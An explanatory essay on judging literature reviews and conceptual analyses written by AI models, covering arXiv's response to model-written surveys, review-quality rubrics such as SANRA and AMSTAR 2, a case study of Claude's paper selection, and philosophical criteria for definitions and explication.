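# Judging literature reviews and conceptual analyses written by AI models

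## What is being judged, and why it is hard

A literature review finds, selects, organises and assesses what researchers have published on a question. A conceptual analysis clarifies a concept or a contested claim using definitions, distinctions, cases and arguments. Scholars have long written both slowly, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them in minutes. Someone then has to decide whether the result is good, such as the researcher who asked for it, a journal editor, or a developer who wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one.

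### Three kinds of literature review

In a systematic review, the reviewers decide in advance on the question, the search and the rules for including studies, and they report all three. A second team could then repeat the work and should find much the same set of studies. Medicine relies heavily on this kind of review.

The author of a narrative review describes and appraises published work. Ulster University's guide *What is a Literature Review?* warns that narrative reviewers may not describe how they selected their articles, so nobody can reproduce their reviews. The reader gets a knowledgeable person's account of a field but has to trust the selection. An integrative review falls between a narrative and a systematic review. Its author searches systematically but includes both experimental and non-experimental studies, criticises them and draws conclusions across them, which helps when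 the evidence on a topic comes from several research designs.

Omissions are easier to judge in a systematic review than in a narrative one. If a systematic review omits a study that meets its own inclusion rules, any careful reader can demonstrate the error. Omitting a paper from a narrative review is a fault only if the paper mattered, and judging that takes someone who knows the field. When a user asks a chatbot for "a review of the literature on X", the result is usually a narrative review, even if it is titled a systematic review, because nobody fixed any inclusion rules beforehand.

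Computer scientists tend to call their literature reviews surveys. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) write in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* that surveys summarise a body of work, trace trends, recommend good practice and introduce newcomers to a field. They liken the position paper, a related genre, to an editorial. Someone writing a position paper argues for an opinion and relies more on the literature than on experiments, which makes the genre similar to conceptual analysis.

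### Conceptual questions

We use the definition of a conceptual question from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). A question is conceptual if we have no realistic access to its true answer and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. "Do humans have free will?" is an example, as are most questions in ethics and the philosophy of mind.

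People disagree even about what would settle such a question, as they do with free will. A question can be hard without this disagreement. Nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians agree that a proof or a counterexample would settle it. Toxicologists do not always know whether a given compound causes cancer, but they know which studies to run.

Many topics mix the types. Voting theory, for example, includes the mathematical question of whether a set of axioms for a voting rule is inconsistent and the conceptual question of which properties a voting rule should have.

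An argument on the same topic, adapted from the dataset of Cooper and colleagues, is a small example of conceptual analysis. Under approval voting, each voter may vote for as many candidates as she approves of, and its defenders claim that voters can therefore express their preferences honestly, without strategy. Suppose that Alice likes A slightly more than B and hates C. No objective standard determines what "approve" means, so a vote for A alone and a vote for both A and B are each honest. If Alice is sure that C will lose and fears that B may beat A, she should vote for A alone. Her ballot is then both honest (though perhaps less so, intuitively, than a vote for both) and strategic. The example shows that "honest" and "free of strategy", which the defenders had treated as one property, are different, but it does not show which voting rule is best.

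### How models write these texts

A model without tools writes from what it learned in training, without consulting any documents. It can cite papers that don't exist, with plausible authors and made-up titles, and it has no information about papers newer than its training data.

Retrieval-augmented generation removes part of that problem. Software searches a collection for passages that match the request and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes from them. The text then has real sources behind it, but they may not be the right ones, and the model may not report them fairly.

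*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) defines a deep research agent as a system of one or more language models with web search tools that retrieves and analyses online information on its own and turns it into a comprehensive, cited report. *Deep Research Agents* (2025) names products from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity as leading examples. *Deep Research* (2025) divides the work into four stages: planning, developing the questions to search for, exploring the web and writing the report. The agent reasons between searches, using what it has just read to decide what to look for next. According to *AgentIR* (2026), such agents often go through more than 20 rounds of retrieval on tasks that would take a person hours.

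Searching helps a literature review more than it helps a conceptual analysis. An agent can find out what philosophers have argued about free will by reading forty papers, but it still has to work out which arguments succeed.

AI systems can produce papers cheaply. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI across the whole research process, cites one system that generated complete research papers for roughly $15 each and another that produced 100 in a single uninterrupted run of 228 hours. A review should cost no more, because it needs no experiments.

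### What the volume did to arXiv

The effect showed early at arXiv, the open repository where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other quantitative fields post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. On 31 October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv's computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The news site The Decoder reported that authors must supply proof, and that arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

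The ban applies only to unrefereed reviews, though some accounts describe it as a ban on all reviews. arXiv said it was enforcing an old rule, since reviews and position papers had never been among its official content types and moderators had accepted them at their discretion. It said it was doing so because of the volume of submissions. The news site 404 Media quoted arXiv as receiving hundreds of review articles, with computer science the worst affected category. arXiv complained that many of these were little more than annotated bibliographies, which list papers with a few lines of summary under each.

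arXiv published no data with the announcement, so Elazar and Antoniak collected some. They sampled computer science papers from before and after the arrival of ChatGPT, sorted them into reviews (including position papers) and everything else, and ran two detectors of model-written text over the titles and abstracts. The Alpha method estimates the share of model-written text in a whole collection from the adjectives that occur in it. Pangram, a commercial classifier, labels papers one at a time.

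| Estimated share of model-written papers, computer science | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Alpha | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Other papers, Alpha | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Reviews, Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

The detectors' estimates point in the same direction but differ a good deal in level, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The Alpha method flagged 13.1% of reviews from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, while Pangram flagged none. The figures above include a correction for the Alpha method's bias.

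So arXiv was right that reviews are more often model-written than other papers are. But the rule doesn't cover most model-written papers. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that model-written papers of other kinds outnumber model-written reviews almost six to one, because there are so many more papers of other kinds. The rule also affects some fields much more than others, since their classifier counted 49.2% of papers in the Computers and Society subcategory as reviews, against 2.4% in Computer Vision. And a detector can only estimate who wrote a text, not whether the text is good.

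arXiv added further restrictions in 2026. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, and in May it announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked model output. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as a citation to a paper that does not exist. In October arXiv limited each author to two submissions per month. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years and then roughly doubled again in two.

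Moderators can apply all of these measures without deciding whether a review is good. The 2025 rule leaves that decision to journals and conferences, the suspensions penalise authors for traces that any attentive reader can recognise, and the monthly limit only reduces the number of submissions. This is sensible enough for an organisation that depends on volunteers, but someone else still has to make the harder judgment about quality.

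### Why checking is hard

Literature reviews and conceptual analyses are hard to judge because there is no answer key. Conceptual questions lack one by definition. Parts of a review have right answers, such as whether a cited paper exists, but no one can look up the correct review of a field, and two good reviewers would write different ones.

Cooper and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by judging arguments rather than conclusions. Suppose that Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most total good, and Bob objects that the theory fails when the amounts of good are infinite. Even if we don't know whether utilitarianism is true, we can say that Bob's objection is sensible if Alice has not addressed the infinite case, and nearly irrelevant if she restricted her claim to finite cases from the start. Cooper and colleagues admit that their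 approach is hard to justify theoretically. They instead observe that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and textbooks teach those arguments. This is decent evidence that experts can agree on which arguments deserve a reply, but weaker evidence that they can agree on how good each argument is, so that agreement has to be measured.

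A well-organised survey in fluent English used to be fair evidence that its author had read the papers, because writing one without reading them took nearly as much work. Now that models can write such surveys, it no longer is. Kong and colleagues warn that fluent manuscripts can conceal unsupported claims, and they find across the stages of research that AI systems produce plausible output faster than anyone can show it to be correct. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, compare the result to a denial-of-service attack, with the research community in the place of a server that receives so many requests it cannot serve its real users.

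Few people can judge the substance behind the prose, and they have little time. Cooper and colleagues estimate that an expert needs about 5 to 15 minutes to rate one short critique of one short text. Their dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of them. At that pace, her ratings alone would take about 120 to 360 hours. A full review takes longer to judge. A reader who spends five minutes on each of a hundred cited papers needs more than eight hours, before checking whether the review left anything out.

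### Why AI safety researchers care

In most uses of AI, a bad text does limited harm because somebody eventually tries its recommendation and sees it fail. Much of the work that would reduce the risks of advanced AI is not corrected this way, because nobody can repeat the arrival of a very capable AI system under different rules and compare the results. Researchers therefore depend largely on argument when they choose among proposals for governing such systems or for preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between them.

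*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents an index of how well models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify by experiment or proof. The group works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They built the index because they expect that once models can do risk-reducing work as well as human experts, the output of AI systems and their users may far exceed what people produce unaided. But current training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback, so models tend to be worse at questions that can't be verified in these ways. If that holds, models will produce a large amount of the work that is hardest to check, and a developer who wants to improve that work must first be able to measure its quality.

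### Terms of measurement

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring a text on each. A *pairwise comparison* is a judgment of which of two texts is better, rather than a score for each. A *model judge* is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a human expert.

*Expert agreement* is how often, or how closely, experts' verdicts match when they judge the same text independently. One common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Elazar and Antoniak discussed definitions and examples, then each sorted 200 papers into reviews and non-reviews, reaching a kappa of 0.85. They were only identifying reviews, which is much easier than judging whether a review is good.

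*Rank correlation* measures how closely two judges agree on the order of the same texts. It ranges from 1 for an identical order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for a complete reversal. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a model judge that scores every text two points too high can still have a perfect rank correlation with the experts.

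## What experts look for in a literature review

Scholars wrote criteria for literature reviews long before models could write any. They had people in mind, mostly doctoral students and people writing medical papers. Some of their assumptions about people don't hold for models, but most of the criteria still apply.

### Four schemes

In *Scholars Before Researchers*, Boote and Beile (2005) proposed a rubric for literature reviews in education dissertations, with 12 criteria in five categories. The one criterion for coverage is whether the author justified which studies to include and which to leave out. Six criteria cover synthesis. The author should separate what researchers have done from what remains to be done, place the topic in the wider literature and in its history, clarify the vocabulary, set out the important variables, and arrive at a new perspective. Two criteria on methodology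 cover how researchers in the field got their results and whether their methods support their claims. Two on significance cover why the problem matters to practitioners and to scholars. The last criterion, on rhetoric, is whether the review has a clear structure.

Judges score each criterion from 1 to 3, except research methods, which has a fourth level for an author who introduces new methods to fix problems with the old ones. For offering a new perspective, an author who accepts the literature at face value gets 1, and one who offers some critique gets 2.

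Boote and Beile applied the rubric to 12 dissertations from three American colleges of education. They found low scores and described the worst reviews as "mere disjointed summaries of a haphazard collection of literature". All 12 authors had received their doctorates, so a human-written review is not automatically a good standard for judging a model's, even if a committee of experts approved it.

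Three medical editors, Baethge, Goldbeck-Wood and Mertens (2019), designed the Scale for the Assessment of Narrative Review Articles (SANRA) for everyday editorial work. It has only six items: the importance of the review, its aims, the description of the literature search, referencing, scientific reasoning, and the presentation of relevant data. Each item scores 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 12.

The three editors who wrote the scale tested it by independently scoring 30 manuscripts submitted to a German medical journal. The mean score was 6.0. The intra-class correlation, which measures consistency between raters and is 1 when they agree perfectly about how the manuscripts differ, was 0.77 for the average of the three editors' scores. The same data imply only about 0.52 for one editor working alone. On individual items, all three gave the same score 30.6% of the time. Baethge and colleagues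 acknowledge that raters less familiar with the scale may agree less.

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) provides a checklist for authors, with 27 items in seven sections that a report of a systematic review should contain. The items include the rules for selecting studies, the full search strategy for every database, and the number of people who screened each record.

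AMSTAR 2 is for readers who must decide how far to trust a finished review of health care studies. Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *AMSTAR 2*, wrote 16 questions about how the reviewers worked, and the reader answers each with yes, no or, in some cases, partial yes. If the review doesn't contain the information, the answer is no. Shea and colleagues treat seven of the items as critical:

- a protocol registered before the review began
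- an adequate literature search
- reasons for excluding individual studies
- an assessment of the risk of bias in each included study, meaning the ways its design could distort its result
- appropriate statistical methods for combining results
- attention to the risk of bias when interpreting the results
- an investigation of publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results are likelier to reach print

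One critical flaw lowers the reader's confidence in the review to "low", and more than one lowers it to "critically low", however good the rest is.

| | Meant for | Items | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissertation rubric | Reviews in education dissertations | 12 | 1 to 3, one item to 4 | A score per criterion |
| SANRA | Narrative reviews in medicine | 6 | 0 to 2 | A total out of 12 |
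| PRISMA 2020 | Authors reporting a systematic review | 27 | None | A completed checklist |
| AMSTAR 2 | Readers of systematic reviews in health care | 16 | Yes, partial yes or no | One of four levels of confidence |

### What the criteria mean

All four schemes include some version of justified selection. Critics of Boote and Beile's version pointed out that even the best dissertations scored badly on it. Boote and Beile replied that established experts can say little about how they chose their papers because readers assume they know the literature, but a doctoral student has not earned that assumption. A model has not earned it either, so its review should explain how it chose its papers. The list of excluded studies is also worth asking for because, as Shea and colleagues observe, nobody can tell what effect the exclusions had without it.

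A review can have good coverage without citing everything. Boote and Beile suggest that an author with very little literature on her topic may need to look at similar research in other fields, while an author with a great deal should concentrate on the best evidence or a few key conceptual papers. None of the four schemes has an item for whether an important paper is missing, so a judge using them infers good coverage from the search or the author's account of it. That inference is safer for a systematic review than for a chatbot's narrative review. Measuring coverage directly requires an independent list of important papers, as described later under checking references.

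The schemes are also weak at checking whether a review reports its sources accurately. A reader using AMSTAR 2 checks that two people extracted the data from each study, which guards against slips. An editor using SANRA checks that important statements have references, but SANRA has no item for whether those references support the statements.

Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, found a subtle failure of this kind in a review that Claude wrote for them about sustainable food. Claude reported that nature conservation provides less than 10% of income for 81% of participating Dutch farms, and concluded that this raised questions about whether market-based transitions are viable. The figures were correct, so a checker who looked only at the numbers would have passed the sentence. But in the cited paper, the figures were part of an argument that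 subsidies had been essential to keep farmers doing conservation work.

A good reviewer also weighs evidence by its quality. Three weak studies that agree don't necessarily outweigh one strong study that disagrees, and a review that counts them as three against one is misleading even if it describes each correctly. Three of the AMSTAR 2 questions cover whether the reviewers assessed the risk of bias, examined its effect on the combined result, and took it into account in their conclusions. Lahlou and colleagues found that Claude's reviews did not distinguish well between stronger and weaker studies. When they had models rate papers for relevance, the ratings were also less spread out than the human raters', with almost everything rated moderately relevant.

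A gap in the literature should be specific enough to give the next researcher something to do, as in "no trial has followed patients for longer than a year." The statement "more research is needed" is true of every topic. A claimed gap can also be false. One of Claude's reviews for Lahlou and colleagues recommended that future research explore power dynamics and the experiences of the Global South, but a second review, written from other papers in the same collection, showed that researchers had already done much of this. A judge who reads "little is known about X" should spend a few minutes searching for X.

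Finally, the author should explain the method. Page and colleagues want authors to report when they last searched each source and what automation tools they used to select studies. For a review written by a model, it seems reasonable to add the model's name, the prompts and the list of documents it retrieved. Even these details leave much unexplained. Lahlou and colleagues point out that the user of a chatbot doesn't know how far down the search results the model went, whether it read whole papers or only abstracts, or how much it missed because of paywalls. They expect paywalls to exclude books and older work in particular, which often contain a field's founding ideas.

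### Organising by concept

Webster and Watson (2002), in *Analyzing the Past to Prepare for the Future*, told information systems researchers to organise reviews by concept. They called this concept-centric, and the simpler approach of taking papers one at a time author-centric. They recommended making a matrix before writing, with a row for each article and a column for each concept, and marking which articles deal with which concepts. A reviewer who writes from the columns has to say what the articles together show about each concept, instead of summarising them one by one. An almost empty column may also point to a gap in the literature.

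Torraco (2005), in *Writing Integrative Literature Reviews*, wanted reviewers to arrange the literature well and also to critique and synthesise it into a new framework or perspective. This might be a classification of earlier work, a new model of the phenomenon, or a set of questions for further research.

A concept-centred review has to connect the papers under each heading as well as name the headings after concepts. Lahlou and colleagues asked Claude to sort the papers into categories, and it did, but they found no logical links between the papers within a category. A model can easily produce the headings of a concept-centred review and put an author-centred list under each.

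The difference is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that three researchers have studied whether text-message reminders stop patients from missing appointments. (The researchers and their studies are invented.) One review contains this paragraph:

> Adler ran a randomised trial of text reminders with 2,000 patients at a city hospital. Reminders cut missed appointments from 20% to 14%, and most patients who missed one said they had forgotten it. Brandt ran a randomised trial with 2,000 patients at rural clinics. Reminders made no difference, and patients most often blamed a lack of transport. Castro studied 300 patients at a suburban clinic who could choose whether to receive reminders. Those who signed up missed 8% of their appointments, and the others missed 22%.

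Another review contains this one:

> Text reminders seem to help patients who forget their appointments but not patients who cannot get to the clinic. Adler's randomised trial found that reminders cut missed appointments from 20% to 14% at a city hospital, where forgetting was the main reason for absence. Brandt's randomised trial found no effect at rural clinics, where the main reason was transport. Neither trial reported results separately for patients with and without transport, which would test this explanation directly. Castro reports a much larger difference, with 8% of appointments missed with reminders and 22% without, but her patients chose whether to receive reminders, and people who sign up may be more careful about appointments anyway.

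The two paragraphs contain nearly the same facts. Every sentence in the first is accurate, and its references would pass any check. But on Boote and Beile's rubric, a reviewer would give it 1 for perspective, because it reports all three studies at face value, and 1 for distinguishing what has been done from what needs doing. It mentions that two studies were randomised but doesn't use this. A reader who wants to know whether reminders work has to synthesise the studies herself, and a hurried reader may conclude that two of the three found an effect.

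A reviewer would give the second paragraph high marks on those criteria. It opens with a claim that appears in none of the three studies, uses the difference in design to explain why Castro's result deserves less weight, and identifies a gap precisely enough for someone to fill it.

She should also be more suspicious of the second paragraph. She can check each sentence of the first against one paper, but no paper confirms the second's opening claim, so she has to judge whether it follows. Cities and rural areas differ in many ways besides transport, and two trials can't rule out those other differences as the explanation. Without "seem to", the claim would therefore be overstated.

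Some paragraphs only look like synthesis. Adding "by contrast, Brandt" and "similarly, Castro" to the first paragraph would make it read more smoothly, but it would still not explain why the results differ. Lahlou and colleagues often found this problem in Claude's writing, which used connecting words to link similar or different findings without analyzing the causes.

### A complete checklist can accompany a poor review

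PRISMA 2020 is probably the easiest of the four schemes to misuse. According to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, authors should report their methods and results in enough detail for readers to assess how trustworthy the findings are. But an author can report clearly that she searched one database with one keyword and screened the results alone, and her review will still be bad. Page and colleagues explicitly warn against using PRISMA 2020 to assess the conduct or methodological quality of a review.

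Shea and colleagues also warned in 2017 that the quality of a report may reflect how well its authors write more than how well they conducted the review. That warning matters more now because models write very well. A model can produce the sentence "two reviewers independently screened all records" whether or not anyone screened anything, so the sentence alone gives a judge no evidence about the screening. It is safer to give credit only for what somebody can check outside the text, such as a protocol with a registration date or a file of excluded studies.

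SANRA has a similar problem. *Pregnancy-Recognized Obstructive Sleep Apnea and Maternal–Fetal Outcomes*, a medical narrative review, has an appendix table showing where the text deals with the SANRA items, and rightly adds that the table is not an independent rating of quality. Independent ratings may not separate reviews very well either. *Insights into Metabolically Healthy Obesity* scored 14 narrative reviews with SANRA, and 12 of them got 11 of the 12 possible points. In *Beyond the p Value Dichotomy*, the scores ran from 8 to 11. Other researchers had chosen to cite these reviews, so they should score higher than the raw submissions that averaged 6.0. Still, a scale on which nearly every review scores 11 helps little in choosing the best one. SANRA is better at identifying bad ones, and Baethge and colleagues say that in their experience a score of 4 or below indicates very poor quality.

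Adding up items can also hide a serious fault, and Shea and colleagues advise against computing a total for AMSTAR 2. One review appraised in *Telenursing as an Effective Ally for Improving Patient Outcomes in Diabetes?* earned a full yes on 12 of the 16 items, but its overall rating was low because it did not properly account for the studies it excluded, and that item is critical.

It is less clear how much the writing itself should count. Baethge and colleagues had an item for writing and accessibility in an earlier version of SANRA but deleted it because raters disagreed so much. Boote and Beile kept theirs, partly because earlier research had found that graduate students were more persuaded by well-organised reviews. With model-written text, that finding is as much a reason for caution as for giving marks. Readers need a clear structure to follow the argument, but judges should score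 it separately from the substance. Otherwise a fluent review will get undeserved marks for synthesis.

### What selection does to a review

The study by Lahlou and colleagues is mainly about selecting papers. They are social scientists in London and Paris who study how food systems become more sustainable. Starting from papers they already knew, they used several models to find more, until they had 280. Two of the researchers and Claude each rated every paper's relevance from one to three stars. The two researchers then agreed on the 31 most relevant papers, only six of which were among the 31 that Claude had rated highest.

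The researchers gave Claude the same prompt with each list and asked for a 1,500-word review. From its own list, Claude wrote a mainstream, politically neutral review organised around the field's dominant theory, in which innovations grow in protected niches and then change the wider system. From the researchers' list, which included more work from outside the main Western research community, Claude wrote a critical review, describing the present food system as partly a legacy of colonisation and economic domination. The prompt had not requested either orientation. The second review was also unbalanced, because it listed criticisms of the dominant theory without explaining the theory.

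This is a single case, and the researchers who judged the reviews knew which was which. They don't report repeating the selection, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs of the model. They say that Claude's analysis of the reviews matched theirs, yet Claude called the second review "relatively neutral", although it was comparing it with a version they had edited to be even more critical. The most radical text in the study suggested land occupations and food riots as routes to change, but Claude wrote it later in the conversation, after the researchers had asked it to apply its own suggestions for improvement, so it isn't evidence about selection.

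Lahlou and colleagues take the small overlap between the lists as an indirect sign that models favour mainstream work, but the overlap alone is weak evidence for this. Two random selections of 31 papers from 280 would share three or four on average, so an overlap of six is only a little better than chance. However, the two researchers did not agree closely with each other either. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.31 before they discussed their ratings, compared with 0.17 between one of them and Claude. Two experts from different schools of thought might also choose very different lists. The contents of the two reviews are better evidence of a mainstream preference.

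The main result is plausible despite these reservations, and it is a problem for anyone who judges reviews. A checker could confirm every citation in both reviews and still not know that a different selection from the same 280 papers would have given a very different picture of the field. Judges therefore need to check the selection separately, using material from outside the review.

How a judge should check for a missing paper depends on why it is missing. Sometimes the model had the paper and didn't use it. Claude left out 11 of the 31 papers the researchers had selected, and one of the researchers spent eight hours finding the gaps and working the papers in. Detecting such omissions is much quicker, because the judge only has to compare the reference list with the list of papers supplied. If the model found a paper and rejected it, the judge needs the list of candidates and their ratings,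 so it is a good idea to ask for that list before the model writes the review.

The hardest omission to catch is a paper that the search never found. Lahlou and colleagues call this the bias of ignorance. The first author knew of a relevant theory from outside the mainstream, "arenas of development", and deliberately didn't mention it to the others to see whether the search would find it, which it didn't. Nothing in the finished review would have revealed the omission, so a judge would have to know the field already or rely on an independent search.

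A review can have a political orientation and still be sound, and both selections may have been defensible. The orientation becomes a fault if the author conceals how she chose the papers, or if a competent researcher from another school would find that school's main work missing. A judge who shares the review's orientation will have trouble noticing either problem, so it helps to have judges from more than one school. When that is impractical, the judge can have the model rewrite the review from a different reasonable selection of papers and see which conclusions appear in both versions.

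## What experts look for in a conceptual analysis

A conceptual analysis has no search strategy or list of included studies for a judge to check. The judge should first work out what the author is trying to do, because a serious fault in one kind of analysis may be harmless in another.

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, distinguishes three ways to take a question such as "What is knowledge?" The conceptual project is to spell out the concept we already have. The descriptive project is to find out what kind of thing, if any, we have been picking out with the word, which requires studying the world as well as how the word is used. The analytical project, which Haslanger later renamed "ameliorative", is to work out why we need a concept of knowledge at all and which concept would serve us best. An author who asks whether an AI system can deceive may likewise be describing what people already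 mean by "deceive" or proposing a meaning that would be more useful to safety researchers.

### Definitions and counterexamples

A conceptual analysis traditionally lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for something to fall under a concept. A condition is necessary if everything that falls under the concept meets it, and the conditions are together sufficient if everything that meets them all falls under the concept. Critics test the list by looking for counterexamples, real or imaginary, that either fall under the concept but fail a condition or meet every condition but don't fall under the concept.

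The most famous test of this kind is in Edmund Gettier's three-page article *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Gettier considers the view that a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. He then describes two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know it, because the coins that make it true are his own and he only counted Jones's.

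In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Gettier's article is a good model for judges because he is careful about what he assumes and what he concludes. He states two assumptions at the start: a person can be justified in believing something false, and if she is justified in believing one thing, she is also justified in believing what she correctly deduces from it. Anyone who wants to defend the definition of knowledge as justified true belief can therefore see which assumptions they could reject. Gettier also checks that his cases work against two other philosophers' versions of the definition, which use "adequate evidence" or "the right to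 be sure" instead of "justified". He concludes only that the three conditions are not sufficient, which leaves open whether each is necessary and whether a better definition exists.

A defender might add a fourth condition, that the person must not have reasoned from a false belief. This deals with both cases, since Smith wrongly believed that Jones would get the job and that Jones owned a Ford. But a judge should try new cases on a repaired definition, because the author designed the repair to handle the old ones. In a well-known example, a driver passes through a district full of painted barn fronts, happens to look at the only real barn, and thinks, "That's a barn." She doesn't seem to have reasoned from anything false, yet many philosophers deny that she knows it is a barn. Others think she does know, so this case is weaker evidence against the repaired definition than Gettier's cases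 are against the original.

A definition can also pick out the right things and still be a poor account of the concept. Gerring (1999) points out in *What Makes a Concept Good?* that defining a human as a featherless biped separates us from other species, but isn't what we usually mean by "human". He also doubts that most concepts in social science have necessary and sufficient conditions. Even defining "mother" as the person who gives birth to a child leaves out adoptive mothers. An author who can only offer typical features should say so, and a judge shouldn't then treat every exception as a refutation.

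### Explication

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science and logic, was more interested in replacing unclear concepts than in describing them. He called this explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists four criteria that he proposed for the new concept, all of them matters of degree:

- similarity, which means that the new concept preserves the uses of the old one that the author wanted to keep
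- exactness, which means that it belongs to a clear and precise language
- fruitfulness, which means that it is useful in theories, for example in stating laws
- simplicity, which matters only for choosing between concepts that do well on the other three

Carnap's example was the biologists' decision to stop classifying whales as fish. People ordinarily counted whales as fish, so whales were a counterexample to any account of the ordinary concept that excluded them. Excluding whales is not a flaw in the biologists' concept, which departs from ordinary usage on purpose and is more useful as a result. A critic of an explication has to argue, for example, that the change brings no benefit or that the author has lost a use she meant to keep. The author should therefore say at the start which uses she means to keep. When the logician Alfred Tarski explicated truth, for instance, he dealt with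 "true" as it applies to sentences, not as it is used in "true friend".

Carnap explicated confirmation, the relation between a hypothesis and the evidence for it, by distinguishing two senses. Evidence confirms a hypothesis *absolutely* if the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is above some threshold, and *incrementally* if the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis. Suppose that a test result raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 20%. With a threshold of 50%, the result confirms the disease incrementally but not absolutely. Both concepts are exact and fairly simple, and they are fruitful because they connect scientific confirmation to statistics. They are also easy to confuse, and Carnap admitted that he had confused them in places in the first edition of his own book.

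Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing is lost by replacing them with clearer ones. Each is right about some cases. If an author defines free will as acting without anyone forcing you, and then shows that we often have it, a reader who worried that her choices are determined in advance may fairly complain that the author has answered a different question. The author has to show that the new concept keeps the part of the problem that people cared about.

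### Ameliorative analysis

Brun (2015) describes explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, and distinguishes it from re-engineering them for other purposes. Haslanger's project is partly of the second kind, because she wants concepts of gender and race that help fight injustice, including by identifying and explaining persistent inequalities. She proposes defining men and women by their social positions, with women as the subordinate group. She doesn't claim that this is what people ordinarily mean by "woman", or that it is the only acceptable definition.

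An objection to Haslanger's definition of "woman" is stronger if it shows that the definition fails at its own purpose than if it shows a departure from ordinary usage. Other feminist philosophers have argued that the definition leaves out some trans women, which makes it a poor tool against injustice. A queen who is subordinate to no man would be a strong counterexample to an account of the ordinary word, since everyone would call her a woman. But Haslanger can accept that the queen is not a woman under her definition, because she was not trying to capture ordinary usage.

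A judge of an ameliorative analysis should therefore ask whether its purpose is a good one, whether the proposed concept serves that purpose, and whether another concept would serve it better. The judge should also ask whether the author may keep the old word. Haslanger suggests two conditions for keeping it. The word should keep its central functions, for example by helping to explain the same core phenomena. The change should also be politically acceptable, which depends on the author's goals and values and on the effects of the new usage, including unintended ones. If a proposal fails either condition, the author may need a new word.

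### Are intuitions evidence?

Gettier's argument works only if the reader agrees that Smith lacks knowledge. Philosophers often call such immediate judgments intuitions, and they disagree about whether intuitions are evidence.

Those who treat intuitions about cases as evidence often compare them to a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. If we want to describe our concept of knowledge, it surely matters how competent speakers apply the word. Critics, many of them experimental philosophers who test intuitions by surveying people, reply that the verdicts may depend on things unrelated to knowledge, such as the wording of the case or the background of the person judging it. Some early surveys suggested that people in different cultures react differently to Gettier's cases, but larger later surveys mostly failed to confirm this. Carnap's reply to Strawson raises another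 doubt, which is that intuitions about ordinary words may come from the same imprecision that caused the problem.

Some philosophers say that good arguments from cases don't rely on bare intuition. Gettier, for example, supports his verdict with the reason that Smith based his belief on the wrong man's coins. A reader with no immediate reaction to the story could still find that reason convincing.

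A judge does not need to settle this dispute in general, because how much an intuition counts depends on the aim of the analysis. If the author claims to describe our ordinary concept, a clear and widely shared intuition against her analysis is a serious problem. It matters less for an explication or an ameliorative analysis, where the author may reject the intuition if she explains what is gained by rejecting it. In either case, the judge should look for a reason behind the intuition, and should ask a few other people before marking an author down for an intuition the judge does not share.

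When a model writes "intuitively, Smith does not know", this adds no evidence, because the model learned from texts in which many philosophers say the same. If it invents a new case and reports an intuition about it, the judge should ignore the report and ask human readers for their intuitions.

### Gerring's eight criteria

Gerring gives a more detailed list than Carnap's, for concepts in social science.

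| Criterion | Question for the judge |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | Does the definition fit the way people already use the term? |
| Resonance | Is the term memorable? |
| Parsimony | Are the term and its list of defining attributes short? |
| Coherence | Do the attributes belong together? |
| Differentiation | Can we tell the thing apart from its closest neighbours? |
| Depth | How many other properties do the instances share? |
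| Theoretical utility | Does the concept help in building theories? |
| Field utility | Does the definition leave the neighbouring concepts in good order? |

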